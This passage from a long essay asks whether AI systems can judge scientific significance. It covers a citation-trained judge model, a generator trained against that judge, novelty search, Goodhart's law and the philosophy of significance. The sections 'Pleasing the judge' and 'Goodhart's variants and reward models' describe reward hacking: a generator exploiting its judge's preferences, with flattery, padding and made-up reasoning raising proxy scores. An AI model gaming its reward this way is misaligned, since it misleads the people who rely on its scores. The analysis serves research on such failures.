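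The training data consist of 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them in physics. The two papers in a pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at around the same time, since older papers and papers in busy fields tend to have more citations anyway. Their citation counts must differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. If the more cited paper has 100 citations, for example, the other can have at most 70.

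Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and says which paper has more citations. Its reward is as simple as possible:

*r* = 1 for the right paper, 0 for the wrong one

During training, the model answers the question about each pair eight times. The training method then compares each reward with the average for the group:

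advantage = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 0.6, and each wrong answer about −1.7. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. Training doesn't include an explanation of why one paper did better, so the model has to find reasoning that leads to right answers.

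Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind, with larger differences in citations. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%.

| Model | In-domain test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Scientific Judge, 4B | 77.3% | 80.9% |
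| Qwen3-30B, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Scientific Judge, 30B | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | not reported |

The labels 4B and 30B give the size of a model in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 30B judge beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and the judge did better in mathematics and physics.

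GPT-5.4's result is more relevant to the argument in *OMNI* because the model had no special training on these pairs. It may have learned from ordinary text what kind of work scientists value, but it may also just have memorized which papers became famous.

### Later papers and controlled comparisons

The papers from 2025 are a better test of prediction. The judge's training pairs include only papers published up to 2024, and Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts for the new test in July 2026. The 30B judge was correct on 83.1% of 904 pairs. Its base model was released at the end of July 2025, so that model's training data could in principle have included some of the earlier 2025 papers. On 194 pairs of papers from September to December, after the release, the judge still scored 81.4%, compared with 69.6% before the citation training. This is strong evidence that the model has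 learned something general about which papers other researchers will cite.

It is less clear that the judge can predict long-term impact. The papers had been out for about seven to nineteen months when Tong and colleagues counted the citations. A paper that attracts citations that quickly may be important, or it may be a useful tool for a topic that happens to be popular.

Tong and colleagues tested whether fame or topic could explain the improvement from citation training. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and appeared in the same three months and the same subfield, so the judge could not succeed only by recognising the work of a well-known author or university. In another 245 pairs, the papers had similar embeddings, making it harder to succeed by choosing the more popular topic. Citation training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points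 in these tests, so fame and broad topic cannot explain the whole improvement. However, the topic control is fairly loose, and two papers about the same subject can differ in how well they fit the latest fashion.

The training also improved the 30B judge's predictions of other kinds of approval. The judge agreed with peer reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before training. These pairs were easy because Tong and colleagues matched submissions from the top tenth with submissions from the bottom tenth. The judge's accuracy was 86.3% on pairs that differed in online attention, such as news coverage and social media posts.

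Transfer between subjects was weaker. A 30B judge trained only on computer science papers improved by just 3 to 7 points in mathematics, physics and the other fields. On 160 pairs of biology papers from a different preprint site, the fully trained 30B judge reached 70.6%, up from 65.0%. The judge seems to learn both patterns that apply to science in general and the habits of particular communities.

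### Using the judge to train a generator

Tong and colleagues then used the 4B version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a language model that reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. A new idea has no citations, so its reward comes from a tournament. The generator writes eight ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

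*r* = wins ÷ 7

An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of about 0.71. The generator learns to write more ideas like the winners. Since the reward is relative, every tournament has a winner, even if all eight ideas are poor.

*The Invisible Leash* asks whether a common training method, which rewards a language model when a program verifies its answer, can teach the model anything beyond what it could already do. In response, Scientific Thinker proposed a study called *Beyond the Leash*, which would add a reward for promising solutions that the original model would rarely produce. The proposal is sensible enough, but it stays close to the paper that prompted it, and an expert would have to check whether someone had already tried it.

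Tong and colleagues compared the generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. The trained 30B generator won for 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later papers. Against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat the first two but lost to Gemini more often than it won.

The judges in this evaluation were GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which decided each contest by majority vote. No scientist took part. Some contests included an idea written by one of the three judges. They were given the same instructions as the judge in the training tournaments, which were to read two titles and abstracts and pick the paper with the higher citation count.

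Tong and colleagues defend this method by noting that the three models together reached 84.4% accuracy on pairs of real papers. But this shows only that the models can rank work that scientists have already done and written up. An abstract for a study that nobody has done can include any result. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the ideas by experiment, and suggest carrying out some of them in future.

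### The human's next lesson and the machine's

A machine can learn something from a task that would teach a person nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave some Crafter tasks a second name. Once the agent could "collect wood", GPT-3 classified "gather wood" as boring, as most people would. But the agent had no built-in link between the two English words, so it had to learn each command separately. With the added names, the agent learned 307 tasks in total under OMNI, hardly more than the 302 it learned using learning progress alone.

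Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by explaining the agent's limits in the prompt, which raised the total to 393, about the same as with their hand-made filter. This is a fair reply, since it shows that a language model can account for a learner unlike itself if someone describes that learner. But someone must first notice the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues had the filter to compare against.

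The objection matters less when the aim is to find results for scientists than when a system chooses its own training. GPT-3's first answer would have been the right one for a journal, where an old idea under a new name is trivial novelty. But a robot laboratory might have to repeat a textbook experiment to find out how its own equipment behaves, even if the result would not interest readers.

### The canon and the frontier

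Another worry is that a model trained on past writing learns what people used to find interesting. Its training data includes many accounts of why Einstein's relativity mattered, but none about the next theory of that importance. It might therefore give higher ratings to ideas that resemble earlier successes.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, that their environments may resemble ones in the language model's training data. They reply that such environments would still be useful for training, and that they searched online and didn't find the same ones. That search is a weak test, because it would miss a familiar video game level with different dimensions. They also think that a model could move beyond human data if it kept receiving an archive of its own discoveries, but they leave this for future research.

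The citation study provides better evidence that a model's knowledge is not limited to a list of famous papers. Scientific Judge was nearly as accurate on papers that its base model could not have read as on slightly older ones.

Still, science usually changes little in a year. Most papers from late 2025 will have continued work already under way in 2024, and a judge that had learned the preferences of 2024 could rank them well. An average over 904 pairs gives almost no information about the few papers that change what a field cares about, which matter most for this objection. Tong and colleagues point out that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential later. A judge trained on early citation counts would learn to rank such papers low.

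### Pleasing the judge

A generator trained on a judge's ratings can earn higher ratings by producing better ideas or just by matching the judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is vulnerable to this. They expect any model to show faults once a system is optimised against it, and they warn that training a task generator against a model of interestingness might eventually make that model's judgements useless.

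The systems in this section differ greatly in how strongly they optimize against their judges. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model only labels tasks on a fixed list, and nothing learns to influence its answers. OMNI-EPIC can discard a task after the second check, but it does not train the task generator to pass that check. Scientific Thinker is the only generator here that changes in response to a judge's verdicts, so the problem is most likely to appear there.

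Tong and colleagues evaluated the finished generator with different models from the one that trained it, which partly addresses the worry that it learned to exploit its judge. A trick that worked only on the 4B judge would not have raised the generator's scores from GPT-5.2. But language models may share preferences, such as for confident abstracts that promise a general framework, and all the judges were given the same question about citations.

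A comparison by Tong and colleagues suggests that preferences shared among language models may play a large part in the team's results. They also trained a generator with the ordinary Qwen3-4B model as its judge, without any citation training. That judge got only 58.1% of the paper pairs right, yet the resulting 30B generator beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the much better Scientific Judge was used. If training had no effect, we would expect about 50%, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement did not require citation training. Even a weak judge may help a generator find better ideas, or the generator may have mostly learned to write abstracts that appeal to language models. We can't tell which from the win rates, because language models decided every contest.

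Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings and retraining the model of interestingness on them as often as necessary. Raters could then mark down tasks that the current model overrates. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested this, and it would use up some of the expert time that Tong and colleagues hope to save.

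## The case that any measure drifts to trivial novelty once it is optimised

A generator that learns to write what its judge likes illustrates a wider argument, which applies to formulas as much as to trained models. The argument has three premises:

1. The measure is imperfect, so some items score well but are worth little.
2. Some of those items are cheap, meaning that they take less effort to produce than worthwhile items with the same score.
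3. A search that selects for the score finds the cheap items first, and then has no reason to move on.

If all three premises hold, the search drifts to trivial novelty, and more computing power only gets it there faster. Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The third has support from digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies the best programs or simulated creatures with random changes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman et al. report that researchers often discover they asked for something quite different from what they had in mind, and compare the results to wishes that a genie grants to the letter. The second premise is harder to assess because it depends on what the search explores.

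### Novelty search

Novelty search began as a remedy for a different problem with optimisation. A search that rewards progress towards a goal can get stuck, because the steps that lead to the goal may at first seem to lead away from it. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, therefore dropped the goal and rewarded candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

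ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, a permanent list of candidates that scored above some threshold when they first appeared. The distance is between behaviour descriptors, the few numbers a person has chosen to summarise what each candidate does.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The descriptor was the robot's final position. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, whereas a search that rewarded getting close to the goal solved it in only 3. Rewarding novelty can therefore work very well, even when the reward takes no account of the goal.

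When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 successes for the goal-based search. A robot that left the maze could always stop somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about getting round walls. Even in the closed maze, the search could keep producing robots that stopped at slightly different points long after one had reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find such robots "underwhelming".

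The choice of descriptor also made a large difference. When the descriptor recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the closed maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in different places as the same if they were equally far from the goal. A much longer descriptor, with 200 positions along the robot's route, did not significantly harm performance.

### Counting wood

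Suppose a novelty search trains a player in a game like Crafter, and the descriptor is the number of pieces of wood the player has collected. The archive contains players with 0 to 10 pieces, and novelty is the mean distance to the *k* = 3 nearest neighbours. A player with 11 pieces is 1, 2 and 3 away from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Once that player is in the archive, a player with 12 pieces also scores 2, and the score stays at 2 for each additional piece after that.

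A player with 10 pieces of wood who has also learned to build a table gets no credit for the table, because the descriptor leaves it out. Suppose the descriptor had a second number, 1 for a table and 0 for none. The player with the table would then be at straight-line distances of 1, 1.41 and 2.24 from its nearest neighbours, which gives a novelty of about 1.55, less than the score for an eleventh piece of wood. If learning to build a table takes a hundred times as many attempts as collecting one more piece, a search will gain far more novelty by collecting wood.

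The designer could make the table count for 100 instead of 1. But then the designer would be deciding in advance how much a table is worth, which is what the measure was supposed to determine. The designer would have to do the same for every other skill, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### How selection affects value

The wood example has all the features that the argument needs, but an imperfect measure does not always lead to such a bad result. Suppose that a proxy and the real value of research ideas are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus noise, with a correlation of 0.3. A program generates many ideas and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. On average, the winner's value is 0.3 times its proxy score, with both in standard deviations above the mean:

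| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 |

The idea that scores highest on the proxy out of 1,000 has an outstanding score but is usually only fairly good, and about one time in six it is worse than the average idea. A perfect measure would have found an idea worth 3.24. Searching more ideas widens the gap between the chosen idea's score and its value, but it also raises the value. With errors like these, harder optimisation is wasteful but not harmful.

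The effect of stronger selection depends on how common very large errors are. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied scores that equal the true value plus an independent error, where the true value has an upper limit. They proved that more selection keeps helping if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces somewhat more extreme values, the gain levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are fairly common, the winner's true value eventually returns to the average, as if the program had picked at random.

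A small example shows why. Suppose that an idea's true value is either 0 or 1. Each figure below is the factor by which a given score raises the odds that the idea is a good one:

| Type of error | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | about 13,000 | over 10⁴³ |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

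If a measure's errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than one of 9 that a score of 10 is strong evidence of a good idea. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is mainly evidence of a huge error. A search for the highest scores will then mostly find such errors.

Even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring item a poor choice if they are largest for the worst items. Gui and colleagues simulated six settings of this kind, and in four of them the true value of the top-scoring candidate fell as the number of candidates grew. In the worst case it fell below the value of a random pick. The score's ranking accuracy was still 0.83 in one of those four settings. Novelty scores could plausibly have errors of this kind, since the score of the renamed trapezoidal rule would vary so much with its wording.

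Evidence from real models is more encouraging. Gui and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, on questions whose answers a program can check. Harmful selection was rare, and in the public collections of answers it occurred only in code generation. But those collections had only 32 answers per question. Choosing the best of *N* depends mainly on the top 1/*N* of scores, so a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would hardly ever show up among 32.

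### Goodhart's variants and reward models

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law. The arithmetic above is an example of the *regressional* variant, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds among ordinary items breaks down among extreme ones. For example, stopping somewhere new is a good sign of skill in a closed maze but not in an endless empty field.

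In the *causal* variant, someone raises the proxy directly and the value does not rise with it. Important papers tend to attract citations, but citing your own paper more often will not make it more important. In the *adversarial* variant, people with other aims learn how the measure works and exploit it, as when an author invents new terms to pass a novelty check. A generator trained against a judge can cause similar damage without any such intent.

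The best-known measurements of this kind of damage come from reward models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the classic experiment, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Gao's team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, optimised a language model against a proxy for the gold model, and tracked the gold score. That score rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original, then stalled or fell.

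*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the proxy score keeps improving throughout, so someone who watched only that score would see no problem. Longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning all contribute to the gap between the score and actual quality. The survey reports a similar decline in quality with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so dropping the explicit score is not enough to prevent the problem.

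Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the improvement in real value is at most about

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(*pM*)})

where σ is the spread of real values, *K* is the permitted distance from the original model, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The limit grows extremely slowly with data. If *p* is 1, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons.

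In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller proxy models on the labels. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This strongly supports the formula as a description of how one language model learns another's preferences, but human judgements of research may behave differently.

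The formula counts against the plan by Zhang and colleagues to keep retraining a model of interestingness on new human ratings, since each further gain would need many more ratings than the last. But the formula assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their value. Ratings of items that the model currently overrates might improve the model much more.

### Measures that change and spaces that fill up

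One reply to the second premise is that easily produced items can be made to lose their reward once they are familiar. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, replaced the archive with two neural networks. The first is random and never changes, and the second learns to copy the first's output on every behaviour the search has produced so far. A candidate's novelty is the difference between the two outputs, which should be large for unfamiliar behaviours and shrink with training. The method also avoids two weaknesses of the archive. If the archive is too small, the search can keep revisiting the same behaviours, because those that have dropped out of the archive count as new again. When descriptors contain very many numbers, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away.

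This reply works against repetition but not against all easily produced variation. The archive in the wood example also changes with every new piece, and the next piece still scores 2. Compression progress would stop rewarding extra wood once the learner could count, but the reply still fails if each item is easy to produce and has its own rule, as the scrambled files do.

Another way to deny the second premise is to bound the search space, as the outer walls bounded the maze, so that trivial novelty eventually runs out. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that even after the space was full, the search continued to favour evolvable candidates, meaning those whose offspring spread widely and evenly over the space. Some areas are always slightly emptier than others, so the search keeps selecting offspring that can jump into them. This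 requires the set of earlier behaviours to keep changing. When the researchers restarted with random candidates and froze that set, evolvability stayed low.

The result held for 1,000 generations in a maze and with a robot arm that pushed a ball. Doncieux and colleagues think it may fail where small changes ruin a solution, as with walking robots that easily fall over. The bounded space also has to be the right one. If the descriptor were the direction the robot faces at the end, a robot could fill the space by turning on the spot. Research ideas are harder to fit in a bounded space because there are always more quantities to vary and more ways to word a proposal. Evolvability is how much variety a candidate can lead to, which could be useful in research but differs from significance.

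A minimal criterion restricts the search more flexibly than walls do, by rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet some basic requirement. Lehman and Stanley compare this to natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In the open maze, requiring robots to stay inside would presumably restore most of the benefit of the walls. In science, a program could require that a result be reproducible or a proof be correct. That would remove worthless items, such as the table of random numbers, from the glucose laboratory's list, but the 80-gram test would pass, because trivial items often meet every requirement that good ones do.

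### Ensembles and light selection

Ensembles, which combine several measures, address the first premise by making the measure less imperfect. If five judges each have a correlation of 0.3 with real value and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of about 0.58. The top-scoring idea out of 1,000 then has an expected real value 1.86 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.97 for a single judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected value is only about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean. Both Gui and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation. An ensemble of language models is less promising for judging research ideas if the models share many of their preferences, as the results from Scientific Thinker suggest.

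Selecting lightly is a way to keep the measure unchanged and reject the third premise, because a search can stop before it reaches the worst errors. Stopping early may not lose much of the gain. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.3, the top-scoring of 10 ideas gives almost half the gain of the top-scoring of 1,000. Gui and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure. They used half of the data to check whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on the number of candidates. They tested the limit on the other half and found that the first check reliably predicted where a limit would help.

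The procedure requires the true value of the sample answers, which is easy to check for a maths problem but can take decades to establish for a scientific idea. A limit on each round also offers less protection when each round of a search builds on the winners of the last. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten may favour the same superficial trick every time, and the effect accumulates even though each round selects only weakly.

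## The case that significance depends on the observer and is known only afterwards

If it takes decades to establish what a scientific idea is worth, a score computed today may measure something else. This argument usually relies on two claims. The *relativity thesis* is that a result is significant only for some observer or community. The *hindsight thesis* is that nobody can tell whether a result is significant until they have seen what it led to.

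The two claims often appear together, but neither implies the other. Suppose a hospital buys a new glucose analyser and a technician offers to measure the error in its readings. The result will matter to hardly anyone outside that hospital, but the staff know before the work begins that it matters to them. Now suppose the significance of a mathematical lemma were the number of later theorems whose proofs use it. That number would be the same for every observer, but nobody could know it when the lemma appeared.

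If significance depends on the observer, anyone building a program that chooses research has to decide whose judgement the program should approximate. But if significance is known only afterwards, there may be no judgement to approximate when the program has to choose.

### Whose standards

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) lists three criteria by which scientists judge each other's work: plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value has three components: accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject matter. A field can make up for weakness in one component with strength in another. For example, physics studies dull objects, but very accurately and with theories of wide scope, while biology is less accurate but studies living things, which are more interesting.

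Polanyi defines originality as the degree of surprise that a discovery should cause among scientists, much as a patent office asks whether an invention would surprise people who know the trade. He separates originality from importance, writing that the discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious but had no great systematic importance.

Some of these criteria resemble formulas from earlier in the debate. The prediction error of a model trained on a wide range of literature is a rough measure of surprise, and compression progress partly resembles systematic importance. Intrinsic interest is harder to compute because it depends on the people doing the science, who find a living cell more interesting than a pebble for reasons that are not in the data.

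In Polanyi's account, the observer who judges whether a result is important is a network of thousands of scientists, each holding only part of the overall opinion, so one scientist's liking a result isn't enough to make it important. Each scientist can judge only a tiny part of science, but that part includes some neighbouring fields and overlaps with what other scientists can judge. Polanyi thinks these overlaps produce common standards from astronomy to medicine. He asserts that the network agrees, but gives no measurements.

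The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the relativity thesis a more explicit structure in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He draws a field as a *significance graph*, whose nodes are questions, claims, instruments and techniques, and whose arrows show how one node gets its significance from another. For the glucose laboratory, a chain might start with the wish to prevent the complications of diabetes, then lead to the question of how fast the blood clears glucose, then to the tolerance test, and then to a rule for the area under the curve. Because the rule gets its significance from the test, it would lose its place in this graph if doctors found a better test, although surveyors and engineers would still need it.

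Kitcher compares sciences to maps. A map of London's underground railway and a map of the rocks beneath the city can both be accurate, and which one is better depends on what the traveller wants. He argues that a community's significance graph likewise depends on its practical interests and its history, so no graph is right for everybody.

Researchers in artificial life, who build computer systems meant to evolve as living things do, came to a similar view by trying to measure their own results. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) include "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions" in their list of what an open-ended system should keep producing, and admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They can't just delete the word, because one of the systems they discuss, by Hintze, endlessly produces new entities that are statistically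 very much alike.

Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros gave a talk in 2016 on the role of subjectivity in such evaluations. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of bicycle gears, which look like an innovation only in a world that has hills and people who want to ride up them. They think the field may have to do without a foolproof objective measure, as artificial intelligence has done without an agreed measure of intelligence. Stanley (2018), in *Art In The Sciences Of The Artificial*, argues that researchers have more to gain than to lose by allowing some subjectivity into their discussions, since subjective impressions had led him to new algorithms.

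### A definition with the observer built in

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, accept that the observer matters and still try to be exact. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, which could be robots, game strategies or papers. An observer who has seen the first *t* artifacts predicts a later one, *X*_T, and the error is ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence meets two conditions, where E is the average over any randomness:

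- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, something harder to predict is always still to come, and seeing more of the past always makes any given future artifact easier to predict. Suppose that a student reads a laboratory's papers in order. These invented errors would satisfy both conditions as far as they go:

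| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Novelty makes the errors rise along a row, and learnability makes them fall down a column.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new, but it can't grasp the principles, so seeing more designs would not reduce its prediction errors. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable. A superintelligent alien could understand them all but might find nothing new in them, so its errors would not rise for later designs. The system produces the same designs in each case but is open-ended only for the student.

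The definition excludes much trivial novelty. Once an observer has learned that a television shows random static, the observer's prediction errors stop rising. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, the observer may still be surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The definition excludes the thousand scrambled files for the same reason, which is an improvement on compression progress.

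An ever more elaborate card game could still meet the definition without mattering to any science. The rules of its hundredth edition would be hard to predict from the first, but easier for someone who had followed the editions in between. Hughes and colleagues can answer that the observer decides what is interesting by choosing the error measure. In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and attends to its method, and a scientist could likewise ignore card games. This is a fair answer, but it means that someone has to decide what is worth predicting before applying the definition. The definition also covers whole sequences, so it cannot be used to rank one paper above another.

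### Measuring a relative quality

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness depends on the observer but can still be measured. Once someone has fixed the observer, researchers can prove theorems about open-endedness and run experiments, for example by testing how well people predict a system's output.

They also require the observer to choose the error measure without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, invent a more rewarding sequence and call the system open-ended. Similarly, if a scientific community settled its standards only after seeing which results had succeeded, its judgements of importance could never be wrong.

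Packard and colleagues describe an attempt by Bedau and colleagues to measure interestingness for a specific observer, a learning algorithm that ran alongside a stream of patents. A new cluster of inventions counted as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. This definition removes the vagueness, but it measures what that algorithm can detect, so a wave of nearly identical patents filed because of a change in the law might count as interesting.

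Even if significance depends on the observer, observers need not disagree permanently. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, if their predictions came to approximate *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Such observers would agree about what is predictable, though they might still want to predict different things. Goldreich (2012), in *On Scientific Evaluation and its relation to Understanding, Imagination, and Taste*, argues that evaluation, like understanding, can have a subjective basis and still claim to be universal. For example, each student has to understand a proof for herself, but the proof is still valid for everyone.

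The relativity thesis does rule out a single score of significance for every observer. Each score would have to be labelled with the community it represents, and a high score for one community would not by itself be evidence of importance to another. The citation judge that Tong and colleagues trained is fairly consistent with this, since training on computer science papers alone helped it only a little in other fields. Because it did help, the standards of different fields must overlap to some extent, as Polanyi expected.

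### Stepping stones

The best-known modern argument for the hindsight thesis comes from Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (the arts organisation FoAM has published long extracts). Generalising from their results with novelty search in mazes, they argue that an ambitious invention depends on a chain of earlier ones, which they call stepping stones. The early stepping stones usually look nothing like the final invention, so anyone who judges them by their apparent closeness to it will rate them poorly and discard them.

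The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Microwave technology was used in radar before anyone thought of microwave ovens. In 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman suggest that almost no prerequisite of a major invention came from people who had that invention in mind. They recommend collecting novel and interesting stepping stones without a particular destination in mind, except when the goal is modest and only one stone away.

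The argument is strong against judging an early step by its resemblance to a distant goal, but much weaker against judging whether the step is worthwhile at all. Engineers valued vacuum tubes for radio and telephony long before there were electronic computers, so they had good reasons to work on them without foreseeing their use in computing. Stanley and Lehman themselves rely on people's ability to recognise an interesting idea when they see it, which would be of little use if people could recognise worth only in hindsight.

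The examples also have a selection problem, because each one starts from a success and works backwards to an unlikely precursor. To find out how much foresight people had, we would need to start with everything that looked promising or unpromising in, say, 1900, and see what it led to.

Polanyi recalls that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Yet physicists had recognised the theory's scientific importance decades before. Polanyi is pessimistic about foreseeing the final outcome of research but optimistic about seeing the next step. He compares scientists to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. None of them knows the finished picture, but each can see when a newly placed piece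 makes another move possible.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the problem of waiting

Philosophers of science argued about hindsight well before anyone ran a novelty search. In the 1970s, Imre Lakatos held that we should judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share core assumptions, rather than a single theory. He called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if its changes only explain away facts that others have already found.

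Scientists can reverse their verdict on an idea long afterwards. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements were whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. In the twentieth century physicists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, and Prout's idea looked much better than it had for most of the previous century. Lakatos used this case, among others, to argue that no one can judge a research programme instantly. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record.

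Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard this tolerant can't guide anyone's choice. If a degenerating programme may still recover, its decline is no reason to leave it. A time limit would give the standard some force, but it would be arbitrary, because the programme might recover the year after. Feyerabend called such standards a verbal ornament. Lakatos answered that he was appraising the record and not advising individual scientists, though he also thought journals could refuse papers from degenerating programmes and foundations could refuse to fund them.

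Feyerabend wins this argument if a standard has to specify exactly when to stop. But a funder only needs to know whether recent progress makes further progress more likely, and by how much. It can then give a stagnant programme less money without giving it none. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's simple computations, the expected saving shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew. If real research programmes behave even roughly like that, a record of progress is useful evidence about the future, and a revival like Prout's would be a rare event that a sensible funder allows for.

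### Papers recognised decades late

Mendel and Prout are anecdotes, and anecdotes can't show how often recognition comes late. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked at about 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century. A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Earlier researchers had picked cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then receive. Ke and colleagues replaced the cut-offs with a *beauty coefficient*:

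*B* = Σ (*s*ₜ − *c*ₜ)/max(1, *c*ₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to the peak year

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and *s*ₜ is the height in year *t* of a straight line from the paper's first-year count to its highest yearly count. A paper whose citations follow this line has a coefficient of 0. If a paper receives no citations until year 10 and then peaks at 20, the line rises by 2 a year and *B* = 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. If the same peak comes in year 20 instead, *B* is 190. A paper's awakening year is the year its count is furthest from the line.

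Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition range continuously from slight to extreme, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Chance doesn't explain the extreme cases. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in time order, no coefficient exceeded 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 had a coefficient of 1,722.

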